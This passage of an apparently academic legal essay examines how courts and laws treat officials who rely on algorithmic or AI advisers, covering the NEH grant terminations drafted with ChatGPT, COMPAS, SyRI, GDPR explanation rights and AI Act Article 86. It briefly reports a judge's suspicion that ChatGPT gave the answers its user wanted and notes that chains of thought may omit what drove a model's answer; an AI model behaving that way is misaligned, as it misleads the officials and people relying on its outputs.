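In *The Unjustified Denial of a Licence*, Zußner and Wang (2026) apply their law to an invented case that lawyers from nine other legal systems also analysed under theirs. Ms Tramp asks her local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk, and an AI program gives a negative opinion. The authority refuses her, saying only that a licence would be contrary to the public interest, and won't let her see the program. During the trial, the authority tries to supply reasons written by a person. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, points out that the program only gives an opinion here, and that the authority has more discretion than it would in awarding a fixed bonus.

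Zußner, who covers Austria, thinks the refusal is unlawful because the authority did not give sufficient reasons. He says Ms Tramp needs a clear understanding of the factors that led the authority to refuse her. She doesn't need the program's source code to have adequate reasons, and it doesn't have to be in the file.

Leonardo Parona reaches a similar result for the EU. An authority that merely points to a program's unintelligible negative opinion breaches both Article 296 and Article 41, even though EU courts don't require it to set out every detail. The contributors agree less about the reasons offered at trial, as these answers from Zußner and Wang and the other lawyers show:

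| Legal system | Can the authority supply its reasons at trial? |
|---|---|
| Austria | No, but the court decides on the licence itself |
| China | No |
| EU | Probably not |
| Germany | Only if it really had those reasons when it decided |
| Italy | Sometimes, but the court may still annul the refusal, especially if the new reasons differ from the original ones |
| Netherlands | Yes, and the court may then annul the refusal but leave its effects in place |
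| United Kingdom | Normally only to clarify reasons it has already given |
| United States | No |

The Dutch answer is close to what the critics of *Chenery* want. Ms Tramp wins her case but still has no licence. At least the court tells her that the authority broke the law, and she doesn't have to apply again just to get the same refusal.

### When the official followed the score

If the hurried caseworker wrote a truthful letter, she would say something like, "I refused your application because the system recommended it and I had no time to check." A court would almost certainly find that reason inadequate. Instead, she pastes in the sentence about the therapist's report, which gives a good reason for the refusal but not the one she acted on.

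She might say instead that she adopted the adviser's reasons. Officials do this with one another's work, as the Canadian registrar did with the analyst's report, and a court can then review the report as if the official had written it. But the registrar had a report to agree with, while a caseworker who sees only 0.72 has not formed a view about postcodes or hospital visits, so it would be odd to attribute one to her.

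The applicant may reasonably disagree, because his postcode raised his score, which led to the recommendation and then the refusal. A court that looks at the agency as a whole could treat the postcode as one of the grounds on which the agency acted, since the agency chose a system that counts it. This seems the better reading wherever staff routinely follow the score. Otherwise, an agency could use a factor that the law forbids by including it in a part of the system that its officials never examine.

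Two sets of contributors to the licence study lean towards requiring the real reasons. Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer say that German law doesn't currently allow full automation of a decision like Ms Tramp's. If it did, they say, the authority would have to find out the algorithm's true reasons for refusing her and present them to the court. Neither the source code nor an explanation a human made up afterwards would be enough. Catherine Sharkey and Caterina Barrena Hyneman expect American courts to require the factors that the algorithm or the decision maker actually used. They infer this largely from credit law, which has its own rules about what lenders must disclose, so their conclusion is less certain for a town licensing a kiosk.

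These answers are compatible with Zußner's. He asks for the factors behind the refusal, and if the authority only copied the program's opinion, those must be the factors behind the opinion. Ms Tramp could learn them from a faithful explanation but hardly from thousands of lines of code. The legal importance of faithfulness to the model thus depends on how much of the decision the official made herself. It matters little for the careful caseworker's letter, but an accurate account of the model may be the only way for the hurried caseworker to state the real grounds for the refusal.

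### Inquiring into the adviser

Many officials fall between the two caseworkers. They read the file, look at the score and give it some weight. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that English law already imposes a duty in such cases. British data protection law has specific safeguards for significant, solely automated decisions, but these do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, so Huq would rely on the *Tameside* duty. When an AI system materially influences a decision, he says, the authority should make reasonable inquiries about whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as about the facts of the case. How much it must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system.

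Courts are lenient in applying the duty of inquiry. Huq cites the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, a dispute about where to rebury King Richard III. The judges said that the authority has the main say in what to look into, and that a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because more inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook, doubts that this standard is strict enough for decisions in which AI plays a large part, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is enough, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more central the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision, and the more the authority must do to meet the test.

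Craig's doubt seems justified. An agency could commission one validation study from the company that sold it the system, and a court applying the lenient test might well accept it. Huq also relies on a Court of Appeal ruling that the wider an official's discretion, the more inquiry matters. That ruling helps Ms Tramp more than the applicant for the allowance, because the allowance's statute sets a fairly fixed test.

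Lord Diplock's other question may be more useful to the man. The caseworker has to ask whether he can cook and wash on most days, and the score, however reliable, measures something else. If she treats the score as the answer, she makes the same mistake as the education secretary, and a validation study would not correct that unless it measured how often the adviser is right about cooking and washing.

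Huq's proposal would also give faithful explanations a legal role without putting them in the applicant's letter. The agency would need them to discover that the score depends on postcodes, and it could check this once, before hundreds of caseworkers begin using it. A caseworker with twenty minutes for each file can't check this herself, but she can ask the agency what it found. If nobody looked, she has little basis for giving the score any weight.

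## How courts have treated officials who relied on algorithms

Since the leading cases on the duty to give reasons, none of which involved software, courts have judged officials who relied on scores, formulas and chatbots. The most detailed record comes from a 2026 dispute over American research grants, in which a language model wrote the reasons.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US agency that funds scholarship in subjects like history and philosophy. In April 2025, officials ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly societies and writers sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in New York decided *American Council of Learned Societies v National Endowment for the Humanities* on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* describes how the officials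 chose the grants.

President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants made under President Biden and rated each one high, medium or low for its connection to DEI and related subjects, or marked it "N/A". Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, then took over. Neither had experience in government or in judging scholarship.

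Fox looked for more grants to end among those marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no, add an explanation, and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

ChatGPT said that a whaling museum's new pavilion involved DEI because the museum had promised an "inclusive" experience. It said the same of the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the digitising of old Boston Pops concerts. Fox copied these explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald replied that grants should continue where the rationale showed no DEI component,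 but that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

The letters to the grantees contained none of these rationales. DOGE sent a form letter with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that they had materially failed to comply with the grant's terms, though nobody had checked whether any of them had. A historian who received this letter could not have worked out that a chatbot had linked her project to DEI, so she could not have disputed the link.

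### The grounds of the decision

McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds:

- The terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because DOGE ended grants for the views they seemed to express and for their association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants.
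- They were beyond DOGE's powers, because Congress had given authority over NEH grants to the agency's chairman and none to DOGE.

None of these grounds concerned the duty to give reasons. The grantees had also sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which courts apply *State Farm*'s "rational connection" requirement, but McMahon did not decide that claim. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that her court could hear such claims about grants, and winning it would have added nothing to the remedy. She plainly thought many of ChatGPT's rationales were absurd, but her ruling does not establish that they were legally inadequate reasons.

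The law on reasons helped the grantees get their evidence. The government first gave the court 27 documents, all from the NEH. In December 2025, McMahon held that these contained no explanation, written at the time, of how the grants had been selected, and that, as under *Chenery*, later rationalisations could not make up for this. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. McMahon had earlier found that the grantees had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority, but after seeing the emails and testimony, she found that DOGE had made the decisions.

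McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from ending the grants again on the same grounds, but she did not order it to pay the grantees. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government appealed on 6 July 2026. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the equal protection question is now before the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit.

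### Whose reasons they were

The government argued that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Judge McMahon refused to treat the government and ChatGPT as separate actors, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames a chatbot for invented citations in a brief.

Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had spared because he read the rationale and disagreed with it. McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that he or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense. She held that AI classifications become a government's own for constitutional purposes when it adopts them in its official actions.

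On this reasoning, the disability applicant's postcode would count as one of the agency's own grounds if the caseworker simply followed the score. But the reasoning comes from a trial judge ruling on constitutional rights, and an appeal is pending. Fox also made the case easier by agreeing with some of the answers under oath. He testified that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the Civil War, counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

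Nobody tested whether the rationales reflected how ChatGPT reached its answers. Fox's question required the yes or no to come first, so the explanation could not have shaped the answer unless ChatGPT did hidden reasoning beforehand. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed which answer Fox wanted and given it, which is plausible, though she neither had nor needed an experiment to support this.

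McMahon learned more by comparing two entries in the spreadsheet. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature, because that one "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the difference was ethnicity. Zhou and Joachims found it hard to prove bad faith by comparing short justifications, but here the justifications stated the unlawful ground, and the court had more than a thousand of them to compare.

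The terminations would still have been unconstitutional and unauthorized if Fox had spent a day on each application and then ended the same grants for the same reasons. The lack of human judgment mattered mainly as evidence. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. McMahon took this as a sign that he had not exercised any meaningful authority. That inference is probably the most worrying part of the ruling for officials who sign AI recommendations, because it doesn't depend on free speech or race. Its strength will vary with the evidence, though, and McMahon also had McDonald's email telling DOGE that the decision was theirs.

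### South Africa's relief grant

The NEH case had a person between the software and the decision, but South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant often did not. The grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that rules introduced in April 2022 made applications online-only. Software checked each applicant's bank account and government records, and in many cases the rules treated the result as final. The grant had 16 million recipients at the start and 5.6 million by 2022, although the government put the target group at about 18.3 million.

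In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. One problem was that the system could count any deposit as income, even if the money was a loan or belonged to someone else.

Opacity does not seem to have been the main problem with the bank check, although Gaffley uses the case to warn about AI, including its opacity. A woman whose brother had lent her money for a funeral could have received a completely faithful explanation, that a deposit had reached her account, but the deposit would still have been a bad reason to refuse her. She needed a better definition of income, or an official who could listen to her and correct the result.

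The government appealed. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations that brought the case told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that 99% of internal appeals failed. If this side's figures are right, the internal appeals probably repeated the software's mistakes, unless the people it wrongly refused rarely appealed.

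At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the judges asked whether the online system shut out people without phones or digital skills (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The government said that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year. The court had not ruled by 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the government was waiting for the judgment before settling its policy on basic income.

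### Formulas that people could not check

Houston's school district rated its teachers with a private company's formula, which estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test scores. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The company kept the formula secret, and even an expert witness with more access than any teacher could not reproduce the scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court held that teachers could take their due process claim over algorithmic evaluation scores to trial. A score might be wrong because of a typing error or a bug in the code, and a teacher had no meaningful way to find out. Correcting one teacher's score could also change other teachers' scores, which made the district reluctant to correct any. The court was willing to let the company that produced the scores keep its method secret,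 but said that if the secrecy denied teachers due process, the district should stop using the scores for employment decisions. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

The teachers needed more than a faithful explanation. If somebody had entered a pupil's result as 34 instead of 84, a feature attribution could have accurately shown that this result lowered the teacher's score, but she would still have needed the original test paper to discover the mistake.

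Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some of them had their budgets cut, and the notices did not properly explain why. The state at first withheld the formula as a trade secret. Once the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained it, they could show that it was based on unreliable data. In *K.W. v Armstrong* (2016), a federal court found that the formula produced arbitrary results and so violated due process. The court also faulted the notices, but clearer notices would not have fixed the formula, which was the main problem.

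The Dutch government also kept a model secret, but had a better reason. Its System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the government argued that people could evade the system if they knew what it looked for. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. The system was not transparent or verifiable enough for the court to assess it, or for people to defend themselves against a flag they might never hear about. The government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and without knowing how the model worked, nobody could rule out that it discriminated against their residents.

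A flag led officials to investigate, and they might find nothing wrong. The flag itself did not stop anyone's benefits. The court still objected to the secrecy, even though a human was involved later in the process.

### A formula without public notice

Arkansas lost a case about home care hours for a more ordinary legal reason. Nurses had used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help a disabled person should receive. In 2016 the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours of help.

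In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the department's new algorithm because the department had probably broken the law by adopting it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment. A trial judge made the ban permanent in 2018. During the dispute, it also emerged that the software mishandled cerebral palsy.

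The ruling doesn't cover what a nurse has to tell an individual patient. It fits Pamuk's argument that governments should justify the system as a whole. In a public consultation, the agency defends its formula once, to everyone affected, before it cuts anyone's hours. Patients or nurses might have spotted the error with cerebral palsy at that stage. However, an agency can still adopt its formula unchanged after receiving many objections.

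### Rulings that accepted the software

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that made COMPAS would not reveal how the software weighed its inputs.

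In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence. It noted that he could check his questionnaire answers, though not how the COMPAS risk assessment software used them. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence, and required judges to explain which other factors independently supported their decision. It also required reports containing the scores to warn, for example, that the weights were secret, that the scores were based on group data, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool classified minority offenders.

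The warnings are the weakest part of the ruling. A judge who reads that a score may be biased does not learn how biased it is, or whether it is too high or too low for the defendant, so she can only ignore the score or follow it with less confidence.

The trial judge also said afterwards that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, since he had the crime and Loomis's record to go on, but he may also have been sincerely wrong about what influenced him. The Wisconsin court's rule ensures that there are adequate reasons for a sentence apart from the score, but not that the judge actually based the sentence on them.

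Canada's Federal Court has taken a similar approach to visa refusals. Immigration officers use a tool called Chinook, which displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet and helps officers write notes with standard wording. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit argued that the use of Chinook made his refusal unreasonable. The court upheld the refusal, saying that an officer had made the decision and that it would judge its reasonableness under *Vavilov* whether or not anyone had used artificial intelligence.

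This is sensible if the officer read the application and the software only laid it out. But it works less well if the officer looked at one row of a spreadsheet and picked a stock sentence, because the refusal would look the same in both cases. Immigration lawyers have complained that the department does not keep officers' working spreadsheets, the kind of record that exposed DOGE's conduct in the NEH case.

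### What the courts objected to

The table gives the main objection in each case and which of the three views is closest to the ruling. The last column is an inference, because none of these courts had to choose between theories of explanation.

| Case | Main objection | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| NEH grants | Unlawful criteria, applied by people without authority | Human judgment, though only as evidence |
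| South African relief grant | Rules that kept out people who were entitled to the grant | Adequate reasons |
| Houston teachers | Scores that nobody could verify | Faithfulness |
| Idaho care budgets | An arbitrary formula and poor notices | Faithfulness and adequate reasons |
| SyRI | A secret model with weak safeguards | Faithfulness |
| Arkansas care hours | No proper public notice of the formula | Adequate reasons, for the whole system |
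| *Loomis* | None that changed the sentence | Human judgment |
| Canadian visas | None, because the officer's reasons were reasonable | Adequate reasons |

Courts seem to ask for more access to a model when the official contributes less of her own judgment. Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS, while the Houston court doubted that the district could dismiss teachers based on its formula's scores, although the makers of both tools kept their methods secret. The main difference is how much the decision depended on the score. A sentencing judge also has the crime, a criminal record and two lawyers' arguments to consider, but a Houston teacher could lose her job largely because of a score. SyRI fits this pattern badly, since its flags only started investigations. However, the Dutch court was reviewing a law that exposed whole neighbourhoods to secret profiling, not one official's decision.

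If that reading is right, much depends on how much the official actually added, and the courts had very different evidence of this. The Wisconsin court had the judge's own assurance, and the Canadian court had evidence that an officer had made the decision. McMahon had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, which contradicted the man whose name was on the letters. Nobody knows how many criminal sentences or visa refusals would survive the same scrutiny. Most might, but an official's own assurance is poor evidence either way.

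The plaintiffs who won these cases relied on material such as Idaho's data and DOGE's prompt. None of the rulings depended on a feature attribution or a similar technical explanation of the model's output, partly because several of the systems were simple enough that people could read the rule once they had it. With a large neural network, lawyers could obtain every file and still not know why it scored their client as it did. These cases give little guidance on what an agency would then have to provide.

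Eight disputes are also too few to support firm conclusions. Two of the rulings are under appeal, and Houston settled before trial. The plaintiffs who won had a union, legal aid lawyers or national organisations behind them. Someone refused a disability allowance usually has no such backing, so they need to be able to find out what the software did before deciding whether to sue.

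## What laws on automated decisions require an explanation to contain

Administrative law's duty to give reasons applies to public authorities, whether or not they use software. It mostly doesn't apply to private firms such as banks and phone companies, but other laws require them to explain certain decisions, usually because a computer was involved. Most of these laws also apply to public authorities, so the man who applied for the disability allowance might be able to use them.

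In the EU, the most important law on automated decisions is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether those words created a right to an explanation or something much more limited.

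### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had assessed her automatically and found her credit standing too low. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more.

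According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) eventually ruled on her case, the company had already told her her score and said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". Strangely, the score showed very good credit standing, even though the operator had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month.

An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019, but the company gave the woman in the case no further information. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so she sued again. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the company owed her her personal data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert said she should also get the scores that the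 same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company's account was true. The court thought that without some check like this, any company could give a false explanation and the right would be worthless. It asked the CJEU what the law required.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the particular result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company must meet these requirements even if its system is complicated.

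The judges held that a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. They suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much a change in CK's data would have changed the result.

The benefits agency could easily produce something similar by telling the applicant that a hospital visit in the past year would have reversed the recommendation. That statement is true, short and open to challenge, but it is not a lawful reason to refuse him, and it leaves out his postcode. An agency could choose the least embarrassing of several true statements, although the applicant could object that it had not told him which of his data it used.

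The word "actually" mattered in CK's case because, if the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company had to explain how it reached the real one. But the judges did not give her a way to check the new explanation herself. Another part of Article 15 lets her check her own data, which would reveal a wrong address but not a made-up method. To detect that, she would need a court or the data protection authority, which can obtain any information it needs from the company.

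Companies can't use trade secrets to refuse an explanation outright either. If Dun & Bradstreet believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it has to show the material to the authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. The interests have to be weighed in each case, so an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with this rule. Under a similar rule, the company behind COMPAS would have had to show its weights to a judge, though not necessarily to Eric Loomis.

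### When a score counts as a decision

The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK, so a credit agency might reasonably say that the operator should explain the refusal. The CJEU had dealt with that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA had given an unsuccessful loan applicant a score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only informed banks, which made the decisions.

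Górski reports that the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would get no explanation, because the credit agency wouldn't owe one and the bank couldn't give one without knowing how the agency had calculated the score.

This reasoning fits the hurried caseworker. If her agency buys its scores from a company and she nearly always follows them, the company has probably taken an automated decision, and the applicant could ask the company for an explanation. The same should hold if the agency runs its own model, though the CJEU was concerned with a gap between two organisations. The careful caseworker decided before she looked at the score, so she did not draw on it at all. For the many officials who read the file and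 give the score some weight, the word "strongly" gives little guidance. The applicant's right to an explanation therefore depends on how closely the official followed the score, which the applicant usually cannot find out.

Borrowers have a wider right under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Górski points out that automated processing need only be "involved" in the credit assessment for the right to apply. The lender must then clearly explain the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision.

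### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that a person ultimately makes. Article 86 applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems, listed in the Act's Annex III, include those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

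To explain the system's role truthfully, the hurried caseworker would have to admit that she followed the score. The main elements of the decision are closer to ordinary reasons, and a feature attribution alone would not give her those. She would have to write about cooking and washing, or admit that she had not considered them.

The Act is less clear about how much the score must have mattered. According to *Article 86*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble describes decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. That is narrower than the wording of Article 86 itself, "on the basis of". Article 86 also applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers it. The "to the extent" wording may mean that Article 86 still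 applies to whatever the directive omits, but he is probably mostly right.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from that date to 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't affect Article 86, because it covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

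An organisation that doesn't want to explain a decision still has two arguments. First, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it can argue that no system on the list legally counts as high-risk yet. Second, the amended Act exempts organisations whose high-risk systems were in use before Chapter III's starting date, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, it exempts them from the whole Act, including Article 86. If a system is intended for public authorities, the organisations that supply or use it have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators left its date unchanged while moving others. That is a reasonable reply, but the text does not settle the dispute, and he might have to wait until 2030.

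He might not even know he has something to ask about, because the Act's duty to tell people that an organisation has used a high-risk system on them is in one of the postponed sections. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, asks in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for EU guidelines that would make explanations useful in practice and connect them to enforcement and redress.

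### Britain's Article 22C

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, applies to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, which the law defines as decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Under Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

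Article 22C does not specify what the information has to contain. Britain also retains the right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. However, the CJEU decided both *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* after Britain left the EU, so British courts may consider the rulings but don't have to follow them.

If a person was meaningfully involved, none of the Article 22C safeguards apply, which is why Huq relies on the *Tameside* duty instead. The hurried caseworker's signature shouldn't count as meaningful involvement, but her agency will say that she took the decision, and the applicant has only her letter. Article 22C probably doesn't cover a decision by an official who reads the file and then gives the score heavy weight. The GDPR might well cover that decision after SCHUFA, and Article 86 was written for decisions like it. Of the European laws here, Britain's gives an applicant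 the least protection when a human and a model decide together.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Since 1976, amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act have required them to give the principal reasons for an "adverse action", such as refusing a loan or making an account's terms worse. The statute and its detailed rules, Regulation B, impose this duty whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision. Shanklin and colleagues note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, clarified in 2022 that complex algorithms do not weaken the duty.

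The reasons must be specific. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. If it used a scoring system, its reasons must be factors that the system scored, and it may not omit a factor that was a principal reason. The official commentary on Regulation B gives the example of an applicant who loses points because of the age of his car. The lender must tell him so, even if he can't see how that relates to repaying a loan, but it doesn't have to explain why older cars count against applicants.

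This puts true reasons ahead of plausible ones, which Shanklin and colleagues connect to the law's purpose of preventing discrimination. If lenders could choose any acceptable reason, a lender that had refused somebody because of race could cite a harmless reason instead.

Regulation B allows several ways of choosing the principal reasons. Lenders may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

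| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| Use of existing credit | 12 | 24 | 26 |

Compared with all applicants, his main reason is his short credit history, which scored 20 points below their average, while his credit use scored 12 below. If the lender instead compares him with applicants who just passed, the main reason is his credit use, which scored 14 points below their average, while his history scored 8 below. Both answers are accurate, and the lender may give either. The choice matters less in practice because notices can list several reasons, though according to the commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help.

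The commentary also covers lenders that use both scores and human judgment. When a loan officer decides by her own judgment, the reasons given must be factors she actually reviewed in the file. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the score was borderline and the officer then refused the loan, the lender must give reasons from both the score and her review. A loan officer who pasted in a good reason from a document she had never opened would break this rule. American credit law requires real reasons more explicitly than most administrative law does.

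### What the decision maker has to obtain

A decision maker can meet these duties only if she gets the right information from the adviser or its supplier:

| Law | Truth about the system, usable reasons or both | What she needs from the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Both, but usable for challenging the result, not for showing that it was right | Which of the person's data it used, and how they led to this result, in plain words |
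| AI Act, Article 86 | Both | What it contributed to this decision, which she must combine with a record of her own part |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Usable information, with truth only implied | Enough for the person to argue back, or nothing if she was meaningfully involved |
| US credit notices | Truth, in specific terms | The factors that lowered this applicant's score most |

Under the AI Act, suppliers must give organisations instructions that cover a system's capabilities and limits, how to interpret its output, and how people should oversee it (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*). These requirements are postponed until December 2027. Until then, an agency may owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86 without having any right under the Act to the information it needs. The agency would be wise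 to include that right in the contract when it buys the system.

### Whether technical explanations are enough

Sovrano and colleagues also tried to work out which explanation methods suit which article of the AI Act. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, meaning whether similar cases get similar explanations. A legal scholar among them judged which properties each article requires. For Article 86, an explanation has to concern the individual case, include the factors that mattered and no others, be stable, and be short. Their score for each method is an average:

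score = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) ÷ 3

SHAP, the method behind breakdowns like the caseworker's, scores highest for Article 86, at (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.80. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, comes second with 0.68. It gets full marks for brevity but scores poorly on stability. LIME gets only 0.40 when the same formula is applied to the paper's ratings.

These numbers are the researchers' opinions, based on published studies. ChatGPT produced a first set of ratings, and the researchers changed every one. They say that a high score doesn't prove compliance, and that SHAP's top marks for faithfulness depend on exact calculation, since faster approximations can be less faithful. Martens and colleagues give an example of two SHAP runs that disagreed about the same credit application, which suggests that this condition is often not met.

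A more basic limit is that the method treats Article 86 as a list of properties that an explanation of a model should have, but Article 86 is about explaining a decision. Even if SHAP scored a perfect 1.00, it would provide only the part of that explanation that concerns the model.

Górski is more sceptical about giving consumers technical explanations at all. A borrower might learn that his age of 55 contributed 40% to his rejection, or that he would have got the loan at 50, but he can't change his age. General statements about a model can also mislead. Income may account for half the weight across all cases, even though credit history decided a particular applicant's case. Yet in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court required disclosure of only the general weights. This is hard to reconcile with *Dun & Bradstreet*, which requires an explanation of how the company reached the particular result.

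One proposal is that courts should read the right to an explanation as including a legal justification. The official guidelines on the GDPR partly support this reading, because they ask companies to explain which categories of data they use and why those categories are relevant. The argument is strongest for credit, where the Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. A lender that considered an applicant's friends on social media would struggle to justify doing so under that rule, even if it explained its model faithfully.

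CK had fewer legal grounds for challenging the decision. Phone companies can generally choose their customers, as long as they don't discriminate unlawfully. Dun & Bradstreet might one day tell her exactly how it turned her data into a bad score, and she could then correct a mistake or complain about a factor. But the phone company doesn't have to show her that refusing a €10 contract was reasonable, unless another law restricts what it may take into account.

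## How closely current explanations match what the model did

European data protection law and American credit law both require true statements about a system, so an agency or lender can comply only if it can get them. An AI adviser that scores people from a table of facts usually comes with a feature attribution, and one built on a language model comes with a chain of thought. An attribution is often correct only for a narrower question than the reader has in mind, and a chain of thought may leave out whatever determined the model's answer.

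### Why two attributions can disagree

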